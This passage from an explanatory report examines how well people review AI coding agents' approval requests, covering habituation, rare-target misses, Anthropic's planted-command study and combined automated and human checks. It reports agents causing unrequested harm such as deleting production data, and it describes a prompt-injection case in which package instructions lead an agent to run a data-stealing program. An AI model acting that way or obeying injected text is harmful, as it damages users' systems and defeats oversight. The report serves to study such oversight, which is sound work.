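Experience can also work against a reviewer. Mosier suggests that it leads pilots to see what they expect instead of what is there. In phantom memory, for example, experienced pilots know that an engine fire normally comes with several indications, so they can more easily "remember" indications that weren't there. Reviewers may also lose skill if the machine does most of the work. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies done without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study had no comparison group,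 so something else may have caused the drop.

### When people reject good advice

People would sometimes do better if they deferred more to machines. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through difficult diagnostic cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a language model, scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access must have overlooked, rejected or failed to ask for many good answers. Pearson and colleagues mention a face-matching experiment in which people overruled software when it was right and accepted its answer when it was wrong. They did worse than the software would have done alone.

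In approval, undue rejection takes the form of a false refusal, where the reviewer blocks a correct command. False refusals are less visible than automation bias because a correct command that never ran leaves no accident to investigate. Someone who studies only disasters will therefore find many more cases of too much trust in a machine than of too little.

In a study using real and synthetic faces, Pearson and colleagues found that participants agreed with 76% of the correct advice and 43% of the wrong advice. They take their results as evidence that people use advice strategically, and at first sight the difference does suggest good judgement about when to listen.

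A comparison with people who had no advice weakens that interpretation. In an earlier study, unaided participants judged such faces correctly 67% of the time, so their answers would have matched about 67% of correct advice and 33% of wrong advice. Correct advice raised agreement roughly nine points above those rates, and wrong advice raised it roughly ten. Both kinds of advice seem to have swayed participants about equally, and the advised participants' overall accuracy of 66% was no better than that of unaided people.

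In the experiment, half the advice was wrong, the faces were in plain view and nothing else needed attention. Most people resisted most of the bad advice, which shows that automation bias is not inevitable or overwhelming. In Dratsch's study, where most suggestions were correct, radiologists followed the wrong ones far more often than people in the experiment did. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but people may reasonably give more weight to a source that has usually been right.

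Attitudes to AI and knowledge of it also affect who defers. Pearson and colleagues found that, among participants who received AI advice, those with more favourable views of AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) describes a survey experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft in a national-security scenario with the help of a decision aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most.

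Task difficulty, people's confidence in their own ability and the way the researchers described the AI also influenced the results. The survey is evidence against the idea that people err only by trusting machines too much, or that a little familiarity with AI is enough to correct them. It doesn't prove that a short course on AI would make an officer more gullible, because the participants were members of the public, not military officers, and the survey compared different people instead of following the same ones as they learned.

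### When following the machine is rational

Relying on a machine that is usually right can produce better results than working without it. Sánchez reports on a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women. Radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and had 44% less reading to do. In an interim analysis, the rate of false alarms was the same in both groups. A radiologist who ignored the AI would avoid its mistakes but probably miss more cancers.

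In Skitka's flight simulation, whether the aid helped overall depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Students with the aid made about 11.2 more correct responses to the 88 ordinary events than students without it. They also made about 6.2 more errors on the 12 events where the aid failed, which left them about five correct responses ahead. The aid was worth having if all errors are equally harmful, but not if an error caused by the aid does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

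The participants could have kept using the aid but treated its announcements as prompts to check the gauges, which were always right and took only a glance to read. Following the aid was a reasonable habit, but in this experiment checking it would have been better. The word "bias" fits people who skip a quick, reliable check like this one better than it fits a developer who has no practical way to test a command and accepts the recommendation of an agent that is usually right.

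Always following the machine defeats the purpose of approval, even if it is sensible for the individual reviewer. If 94 of 100 commands are correct, a reviewer who approves them all is right 94% of the time but catches none of the six wrong ones.

A careful reviewer may even score worse. A reviewer who matched the rates for Hossain's consequence screen (75.8% of wrong requests caught, 14.2% of correct ones refused) would stop four or five of the six wrong commands in the same 100 but refuse about 13 of the 94 correct ones, for an overall accuracy of about 85%. Even before counting the reviewer's time, that review reduces total harm only if a wrong command does at least three times as much harm as a false refusal. An employer who judges reviewers by accuracy or speed therefore gives them a reason to approve everything.

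## What repeated requests do to the review, and how much it then catches

A developer who supervises a coding agent may see a hundred approval requests in a day, nearly all with the same layout and nearly all harmless. Both patterns weaken the review. People pay less attention to a prompt they have seen many times, which psychologists call habituation. They also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare.

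### Getting used to a prompt

According to a standard theory of habituation, the brain forms a model of what it sees, compares the next sight with that model, and responds less if the two match. This happens without any decision to be careless. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at computer security warnings and found that activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*).

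*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tracked habituation over five days. Each day, fifteen people spent about half an hour in a scanner rating the severity of warnings, many of which they saw several times. Their brain activity weakened with repetition, and their eyes stopped at fewer points on the screen, falling from an average of 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. The researchers added new images each day to distinguish habituation from tiredness. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

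A second experiment measured what people did. For 15 weekdays, 102 students installed and ranked three apps a day from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store showed a warning that listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card, and the students had passed a quiz on the list. About a third of the 7,248 warnings they saw included one of the four.

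Students who always saw the same warning design refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% after three weeks. Among students who saw a different design each time, refusals fell only from 87% to 76%. Some of the decline may have been loss of interest, since nothing bad happened to students who ignored a warning, but that was true of both groups and so doesn't explain the 21-point difference.

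The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, so habituation doesn't require many requests a day. They were also more likely to refuse a risky app after a day or more without warnings.

The wording of the warnings differed from app to app, and only the frame stayed the same. The same is true of approval requests. A request to delete "old_exports" may arrive in the same box, with the same buttons, as forty earlier requests to list files. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which people saw a dialog box repeatedly in a short time before its text changed, and only 14% noticed the change at once.

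### Missing what is rare

People miss rare things even when every display is new to them. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search displays for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The effect appears even when people can look for as long as they want, so a deadline is not the cause.

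Experts at their normal work show the same pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old breast X-rays, 50 of them with cancer, to the workload of a hospital's 14 screening radiologists over nine months. Even with these added, only about 1% of the cases they read had cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read all 100 X-rays in one laboratory session, where half the images had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed earlier, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

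Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on the result. They found more cancers there, even though one might expect that knowledge to make them less careful.

Missing rare targets is partly a sensible adjustment. Suppose a wrong command does 100 times as much harm as a false refusal. A reviewer who wants to minimise harm should refuse when

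(how much likelier the evidence is if the command is wrong) > ((1 − p) / p) × (1 / 100)

where p is again the chance that a command is wrong. If half of all commands are wrong, the right-hand side is 0.01, so the reviewer should refuse on the faintest suspicion. If one in 1,000 is wrong, it is about 10, and the reviewer should approve unless the evidence points strongly to an error. The same odd-looking file path can therefore justify a refusal in one job and an approval in another.

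*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell a target from a non-target did not change reliably. Professionals were no less affected than novices. Small studies tended to report the largest effects, so the true average is probably smaller than the published one.

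A stricter threshold should at least reduce false alarms. In the breast X-ray study, false alarms fell only from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be chance. If the radiologists had been as good at telling cancers from healthy tissue in the clinic as in the laboratory, the standard formula would put false alarms in the clinic at about 10%. So working in the clinic probably also made them worse at telling the two apart, perhaps because routine work brings interruptions and boredom.

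There is some direct evidence that boredom contributes to missed targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people looked for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, participants were asked whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when targets were rare. Participants reported their own thoughts during a very dull task, so the proportion may differ for a developer who cares about the project.

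Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A reviewer of commands gets similar feedback each time an approved command runs and nothing breaks.

The rarity of each kind of danger also matters. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A developer who regularly refuses badly worded messages to colleagues may still overlook the first command that would publish a password.

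### What approval rates can reveal

Claude Code users approve 97% of individual requests, which is weak evidence that many of them click through by reflex. Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do, and may well be right, but a perfect reviewer would also approve most requests if few were wrong. If one command in 1,000 were wrong, that reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The approval rate also doesn't show how many of the dangerous commands are among the 3% that users refuse.

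Users approve only 61% of plans, but this lower rate is also hard to interpret. Users see plans less often, so they should be less habituated to approving them. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and they may send one back only because they want the work done in a different order. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which commands were wrong, and the simplest way to know is to insert a wrong command deliberately.

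### A planted command and 1,053 testers

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people would approve a clearly dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They used Claude Code in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to the dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

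Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while auto mode's automated reviewer blocked it in 937 of them (89%). Testers who met the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, but those who had already answered 50 or more requests refused it about 5% of the time. The automated reviewer's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

With so many testers, the usual margin of error is about two percentage points either way, too small to explain the low overall figure. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation, though differences between testers may have contributed. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. If it came late mainly in sessions with many requests, the testers who saw it late may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

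Repetition within a session also can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command even early on. Perhaps they had habituated to such prompts in their own work before the study, or had no reason to expect a dangerous command. In Hossain's experiment, where half the requests were wrong, people refused 45% of the wrong ones even with the plain prompt. The two studies differ in many ways, but the contrast fits the research on rare targets.

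The artificial project probably made the testers less careful. They had no files to lose, and, wanting to finish a paid task, they may reasonably have assumed that the vendor had made the environment safe. Knowing they were being evaluated would tend to make them more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own code.

The testers also worked in borrowed projects, so they lacked knowledge an owner would have, such as that the auditors want "old_exports" in March. The planted commands could be recognised as dangerous from their text, which favours an automated reviewer. A project's owner would be better placed to catch a command that is dangerous only because of something said in conversation.

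Because each tester saw only one planted command, the study can't show whether every tester would catch about one dangerous command in seven, or whether one tester in seven would catch nearly all of them and the rest would catch none. In the second case, a company could improve its reviews a great deal by choosing its reviewers well.

Anthropic was also testing its own product and had a commercial reason to welcome the result, since an agent that stops less often gets more work done. The outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, which gives some protection against biased counting but none against a favourable choice of commands. A fair comparison also needs the rate of false refusals, because software that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's report of this experiment doesn't give that rate for either side. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately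 ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed significantly more than Anthropic had reported, though the test predates the August version.

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI tools, responded the day after Anthropic published the study. He agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that clicking OK every few steps won't keep anyone safe. But he pointed out that the automated reviewer still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He worried more about hidden instructions in material the agent reads. His example was a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a helpful-looking program that steals data, and he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop it. Willison would rather run agents where they can't reach anything that could do serious harm, which would make safety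 depend less on human or automated review.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real use, without the artificial project. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale of 0 to 10, a 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live production database.

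Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

The 6.3% for manual approval and the 2.4% for auto mode are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, about six manual sessions and seven auto-mode sessions per 10,000 would be seriously harmful. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, so the real comparison could be better or worse for auto mode than the published one.

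Users also chose their own mode. Some engineers, such as Kunsman at Gusto, leave auto mode before they touch a production system, which is where an action can score a 7. Manual sessions may contain more serious harm because they contain more dangerous work. The comparison still shows that serious, unrequested harm occurred in real sessions despite a person's approval.

### What a second check adds

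If an automated reviewer catches 89% of dangerous commands and a person catches 13.6%, a company might hope to catch more by using both. Anthropic's figures allow a direct calculation, because the testers and the software judged the same commands:

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
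| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The automated reviewer alone stops 937 commands, a catch rate of 89.0%. If a person can also stop commands, the total rises to 943 and the catch rate to 89.6%.

The gain would have been larger if the testers and the software had made their mistakes independently. The testers would then have refused about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the software allowed. They refused only six (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that the software blocked. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, so the two tended to miss the same commands, probably because some dangerous commands are harder than others for both people and software to recognize.

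A second check is worth only what it catches that the first one misses. In symbols, the combined catch rate is

d₁ + (1 − d₁) × d₂

where d₁ is the first reviewer's catch rate and d₂ is the second reviewer's catch rate on the commands that the first let through. For Anthropic's study, this gives 0.890 + 0.110 × 0.052 = 0.896. The second reviewer's overall catch rate doesn't appear in the formula. A reviewer who catches half of all wrong commands adds nothing if the first reviewer already catches that same half, while one who catches only 5% adds five points if the first misses all of them.

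The same reasoning applies to a second reviewer. *Errors in visual search* reports that when a target is clearly visible, people's misses may be almost completely random, so someone who missed it once could well find it on another look. Misses of hard-to-see targets are more likely to repeat. Two reviewers who each miss half of the wrong commands at random will together miss a quarter, but they will still miss half if both overlook the same commands because those look harmless.

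The small gain in Anthropic's study also changes whether asking a person is worth the cost. In the earlier example, one command in 1,000 is wrong, a wrong command costs $50,000 and a request costs $2. Without an automated reviewer, a person with a catch rate of 13.6% prevents an average loss of $6.80 per request. With one, the same person prevents only about 28 cents, because the automated reviewer has already stopped nearly everything they would catch. A wrong command would have to cost about $350,000 for the request to break even.

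That calculation assumes the second reviewer has only the information the first had. A company that wants both reviewers would do better to ask the human reviewer about things the software can't know, such as whether anyone still needs the folder.

### A model of a reviewer who tires

When each request makes the reviewer less reliable, asking more often can let more danger through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, demonstrates this with a simulation. The reviewer in the model has a reliability r, the chance of catching a dangerous command, which depends on ℓ, the number of requests so far:

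r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches everything up to a capacity of C requests. Each further request lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 100% at request 25, 80% at request 35, 50% at request 50, and 20% from request 65 onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 agent actions, which he had labelled by hand as safe, in need of approval or forbidden. A language model gave each action a risk score, and the simulated system sent a person every action above some threshold. Dangerous actions could then get through in two ways: the score could be too low for the system to ask, or the tired reviewer could approve them. For a capacity of 25, these were the results:

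| Share of actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that got through |
|---|---|
| 64% (the best threshold) | 42% |
| 100% | 57% |

Extra approval requests can reduce the number of dangerous actions caught only if some of those requests concern safe actions. Even the most tired reviewer in the model catches 20% of the dangerous actions that arrive, and an action that nobody reviews is never caught, so asking about more dangerous actions always helps. Asking about safe actions does harm because each request leaves the reviewer more tired and less reliable when later dangerous actions arrive.

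Turan says that this is a simulation, not an experiment. He assumed the shape of the formula, and that assumption produces the result that too many requests are harmful. Two-thirds of his simulated actions were dangerous, meaning they needed approval or were forbidden, which is far more than in ordinary work. His reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early on.

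Anthropic's two rates lead to the same conclusion without Turan's formula. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of wrong commands during the first 50 requests of a day and 5% after that. If the reviewer is asked about 200 commands and the wrong ones are spread evenly, the reviewer catches 8% of the wrong ones. If an automatic check instead selects 50 commands that include 70% of the wrong ones, the reviewer catches 17% of that 70%, or about 12% of all the wrong commands. Selective asking catches more as long as the check picks out about half of the wrong commands. Both results are still poor because the reviewer catches only 17% of wrong commands even in the first 50 requests, and choosing better requests doesn't raise that rate.

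### People and AI in 106 experiments

Approving commands is one case of a broader arrangement in which an AI system makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared.

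On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In tasks where people chose among fixed options, as a reviewer does, the gap was 0.27. Showing people an explanation of the AI's output or its confidence level made no significant difference on average.

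Much depended on who was better to begin with. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54 compared with leaving the AI alone. One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same design for several tasks:

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
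| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had no sound basis for overruling the software, so some of their changes introduced errors.

In more than 95% of the systems examined, the person made the final decision. In the calculation with Anthropic's testers, however, either the person or the software could stop a command. Under that rule, adding a person can't lower the catch rate, although it can add false refusals. A person who makes the final decision can also release a command that the software was right to block. The testers approved 800 such commands. They would probably have approved fewer after seeing the software's objection, but a design that lets users override every block puts those catches at risk.

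Results also varied widely between the experiments behind the average. The average covers only tasks that a person and an AI system could each do alone, which excludes cases where each has a different part of the answer. The experiments mostly measured accuracy or quality, but a reviewer with a low average score may still be worth having if the few errors they catch are serious ones.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, later gave a more hopeful reading of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. They checked whether participants had any chance to learn to tell when the AI was reliable, and found that most had very little. The typical study was a single session of about 30 decisions with no practice, and only ten of the papers included conditions in which people found out the right answers.

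When people got that feedback, they and the AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone, and without it slightly worse, though neither average difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its output. Explanations without feedback were associated with a loss of 0.31 standard deviations, and explanations with feedback with a gain of 0.30, although the uncertainty range for that gain included zero. No study in the set tested the effect of feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others, so the better results in the studies with feedback may have had another cause.

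Their finding seems to conflict with Caruso's, in which feedback made people more likely to miss rare targets. Both could be true if people learn from feedback whatever the task makes most obvious. When the AI is often wrong, people can learn which of its answers to doubt, but when it is wrong once in 1,000 times, they mostly learn that it is right. Mistakes are usually rare for someone reviewing an agent's commands, and the feedback is also uneven. An approved mistake may show up weeks later or never, and a refused command doesn't run, so the reviewer rarely learns whether it would have done any harm.

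## What helps reviewers catch more errors

Better screens and fewer requests help reviewers catch errors, but reviewers who see only well-chosen requests may still approve most of the wrong commands. Other remedies change how many people review a command, what they do before deciding, or what they have already learned about the machine.

### A second person

After the flight simulation in which students obeyed most of a computer aid's wrong instructions, Skitka ran a follow-up to test whether a partner helps. In it, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" used the joystick and pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch the gauges and map while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Both knew they were responsible for monitoring. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

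Pairs did no better than people working alone. On average, a crew of either size missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, or about 54% of them. If two people with that error rate checked each instruction independently and either could stop the action, both would be wrong 29% of the time, so the pair would follow about 1.8 of the six wrong instructions.

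One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people watched a screen for brief flashes, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. But the co-pilots also had sums to do, and the pilot pressed all the buttons, so they could only speak up. In a parallel NASA study, professional pilots in crews of two made the same kinds of error. That study had no pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

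The students had no set procedure for reaching separate judgements before the pilot acted. Cardosi and Lennertz recommend such a procedure for data-link clearances. Both pilots read the clearance silently, and one may announce that a new altitude has arrived but should not say what it is. Cardosi and Lennertz compare this with an older cross-check, in which one pilot reads an altitude back while entering it and the other points to the entry to verify it. That cross-check is credited in aviation with significantly reducing how often aircraft miss their assigned altitudes.

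Few airlines seem to have adopted silent reading. In a review of seven carriers' procedures, one carrier required it, two told the pilot who was not flying to read the message aloud, and four specified nothing. Cardosi and Lennertz base their case for silent reading on how pilots work rather than on a trial, so its effect on how many errors pilots catch is unknown.

The main drawback is time. Cardosi and Lennertz expect crews to read, discuss and answer most messages within a minute. They consider the second reading less critical for simple messages, such as a change of radio frequency, than for clearances that change the aircraft's path.

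For a coding agent, the software could send each request to two developers and hide each one's answer from the other. If each developer caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, together they would catch about 25%, assuming their misses were independent. In the earlier example, where one command in 1,000 is wrong and would cost $50,000, adding the second developer would prevent an average loss of about $5.90 per request. It would also add $2 of working time and possibly a delay. The benefit would be smaller if both developers missed the same commands.

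### Warnings and reminders

Skitka's experiment also compared three kinds of training. Some crews learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and others learned that they had to. The rest also learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | Catch rate |
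|---|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 | 36% |
| "You must check" | 3.31 | 45% |
| "You must check", plus an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 | 57% |

The explanation cut commission errors by a third compared with the basic training. Skitka reports that it also worked better than the plain order to check, but the published figures support this less well. Scores varied so much within each group that a gap that large between the two would arise by chance about one time in seven.

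Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, but it made no difference, as expected from research on habituation.

None of the training reduced omission errors. An instruction on the screen may remind people of the warning, but they get no such reminder when the aid fails to announce an event.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", because students who had heard the full explanation still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. An explanation takes only a few minutes, so even a partial benefit is attractive. But the students began the test soon after their training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last through weeks of routine work.

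### Practice with a machine that fails

People may learn more from seeing a machine fail than from hearing that it can. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 23 engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For about half of them, it then stayed silent during two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected the faults. For the others, it worked perfectly throughout training.

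The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Had seen the aid miss faults | Had only heard a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first unannounced fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second unannounced fault | 18% | 22% |

The difference had almost disappeared by the second unannounced fault, probably because the first one taught the other students the same lesson. In real work, unlike in a simulator, learning that lesson from a fault can lead to an accident.

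Seeing the aid miss faults did not help students question its diagnoses. On the last fault, 74% of them ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Most of these students had skipped at least one of the readings they needed to check the diagnosis, but a fifth had called up every one and still followed the aid. On the first nine faults, the students who later caught the error had looked at 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% among those who were fooled.

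Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the aid failed during training by giving wrong diagnoses. People then checked diagnoses more thoroughly but paid no more attention to the system when the aid was silent. Training seems to help only with the kind of failure people have experienced, so training for approval should include plausible requests that are wrong. A developer who has practised with an agent that overlooks a runaway log file may learn to look for missing information but still approve a bad deletion.

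Dissanayake and colleagues provide some evidence from AI agents. The programmers they studied fixed more silent defects after learning how their earlier programs had performed. But the benefit may fade once the agent gets things right again, so an employer would probably have to repeat the training, and someone would have to keep inventing realistic failures for it.

### Judging before seeing the answer

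A reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the machine's proposal has something to compare it with. Psychologists call this and other designs that make people think before they can accept advice "cognitive forcing". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs in an online experiment and analysed the results of 199 people.

Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people either made their own choice before seeing the suggestion and could then revise it, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it.

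| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People followed it | 64% | 48% | |
| People picked the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

Forcing helped, but people without AI still did much better on these meals. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a pause.

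Across all the meals, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since forcing helped considerably when the AI was wrong, it must have lowered accuracy by roughly five percentage points when the AI was right. In approval, the equivalent would be reviewers refusing more correct decisions. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex.

Later studies disagree about how well forcing works. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants in criminal cases with support from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made them less accurate, especially when they received it before making their own judgement. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's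 recommendations, most markedly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles that language models play in decisions, notes that some researchers have found forcing makes automation bias worse.

Judging a case before seeing the machine's recommendation also doesn't seem to help people notice that the machine is getting worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians worked with an AI system that became less reliable during the experiment. Half saw its recommendation first, and half made their own assessment first. Afterwards, three physicians in each group reported noticing the decline. When the researchers asked directly about changes, ten of the 24 who had seen the recommendation first said the system had become less reliable, as did eight of the 24 who had judged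 first. Trust in the system fell in both groups, so some physicians may have sensed a problem without identifying it.

Requiring reviewers to make their own decision before they see an AI agent's proposal could remove much of the benefit of having the agent. To decide which folder to delete, for example, a developer would have to search the disk, which was the agent's job. In a quicker version, not yet supported by a trial, the developer would write down what must not change before seeing the request. Even a 30-second wait per request would add 50 minutes to a day with 100 requests, so these extra steps are practical only for a few commands that could do serious harm.

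### Answering for the decision

People who expect to justify a decision have more reason to look for evidence before making it. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some students who were using an automated aid accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Both kinds of accountability reduced automation bias.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made a similar attempt to make the professional pilots in the engine-fire experiments feel accountable, but the pilots did not respond, perhaps because their profession already made them feel as responsible as an experimenter could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability, the task and the interface among the factors that appear to affect how strong automation bias is.

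If an employer holds reviewers accountable only for the wrong commands they approve, the reviewers' safest course is to refuse anything unusual, and other people bear the consequences of false refusals. A fairer audit would randomly sample both approvals and refusals. It should rely on a log of what the reviewer opened rather than on the reviewer's memory. If a developer handles 200 requests a day, auditing one in 20 at five minutes each would take 50 minutes a day.

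### Planted test commands

Some airport X-ray machines occasionally add the image of a gun or a bomb to the picture of a real bag. Once the screener has responded, the software reveals that the item was a test. An agent's software could test reviewers the same way by occasionally showing them a dangerous command, provided it never runs the command, even if the reviewer approves it.

Planted tests can measure the catch rate. *The extended hollowed mind*, an article on what people still need to know when AI does much of their thinking, proposes a similar measure, the share of planted AI errors that users correct. Anthropic's planted command and the old X-rays that Evans and colleagues added to a hospital's workload both show that the method is feasible. Measuring one person takes many tests, though. For a reviewer who catches half of them, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points with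 20 tests and about 10 with 100.

The tests may also improve the review by making wrong commands less rare. How many this takes depends on what has happened to the commands beforehand:

| Commands that reach the reviewer | Wrong before tests | Tests added | Wrong after tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, unscreened | 0.1% | 91 | 1% |
| 10,000, unscreened | 0.1% | 1,100 | 10% |
| 100, picked out by an automatic check | 8% | 15 | 20% |

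A few tests may measure the problem without reducing it, as in the hospital, where cancers stayed rare even with the added X-rays.

Laboratory evidence suggests that concentrated practice can help. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with common targets and feedback after every answer kept people willing to report targets later, when targets were rare and there was no feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback on ordinary work can make people less willing to report targets, whereas planted tests show reviewers what they have missed. But searching for simple targets in a laboratory is easier than working out what a command does, as a developer must, so the size of any benefit for approval is unknown.

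Making wrong commands more common will also produce more false refusals. Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests instead of the danger, particularly if every test deletes a database and none leaks a password. They may also resent the tests, as Billings's warning about pilots suggests.

### Taking part in the work

A reviewer who helps shape the work as it proceeds may understand it better than one who sees only the result. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built an agent called PISTA to test this idea in Microsoft Excel. PISTA first shows the user an editable list of decisions, such as how to handle missing values. It then pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, the user can see the formula and the cells it affects, ask questions or request a correction. If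 the correction changes later calculations, PISTA creates a new version of the remaining steps and keeps the old one for comparison.

Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, each did one financial task with PISTA and another with an ordinary agent that made all its changes and then summarised them.

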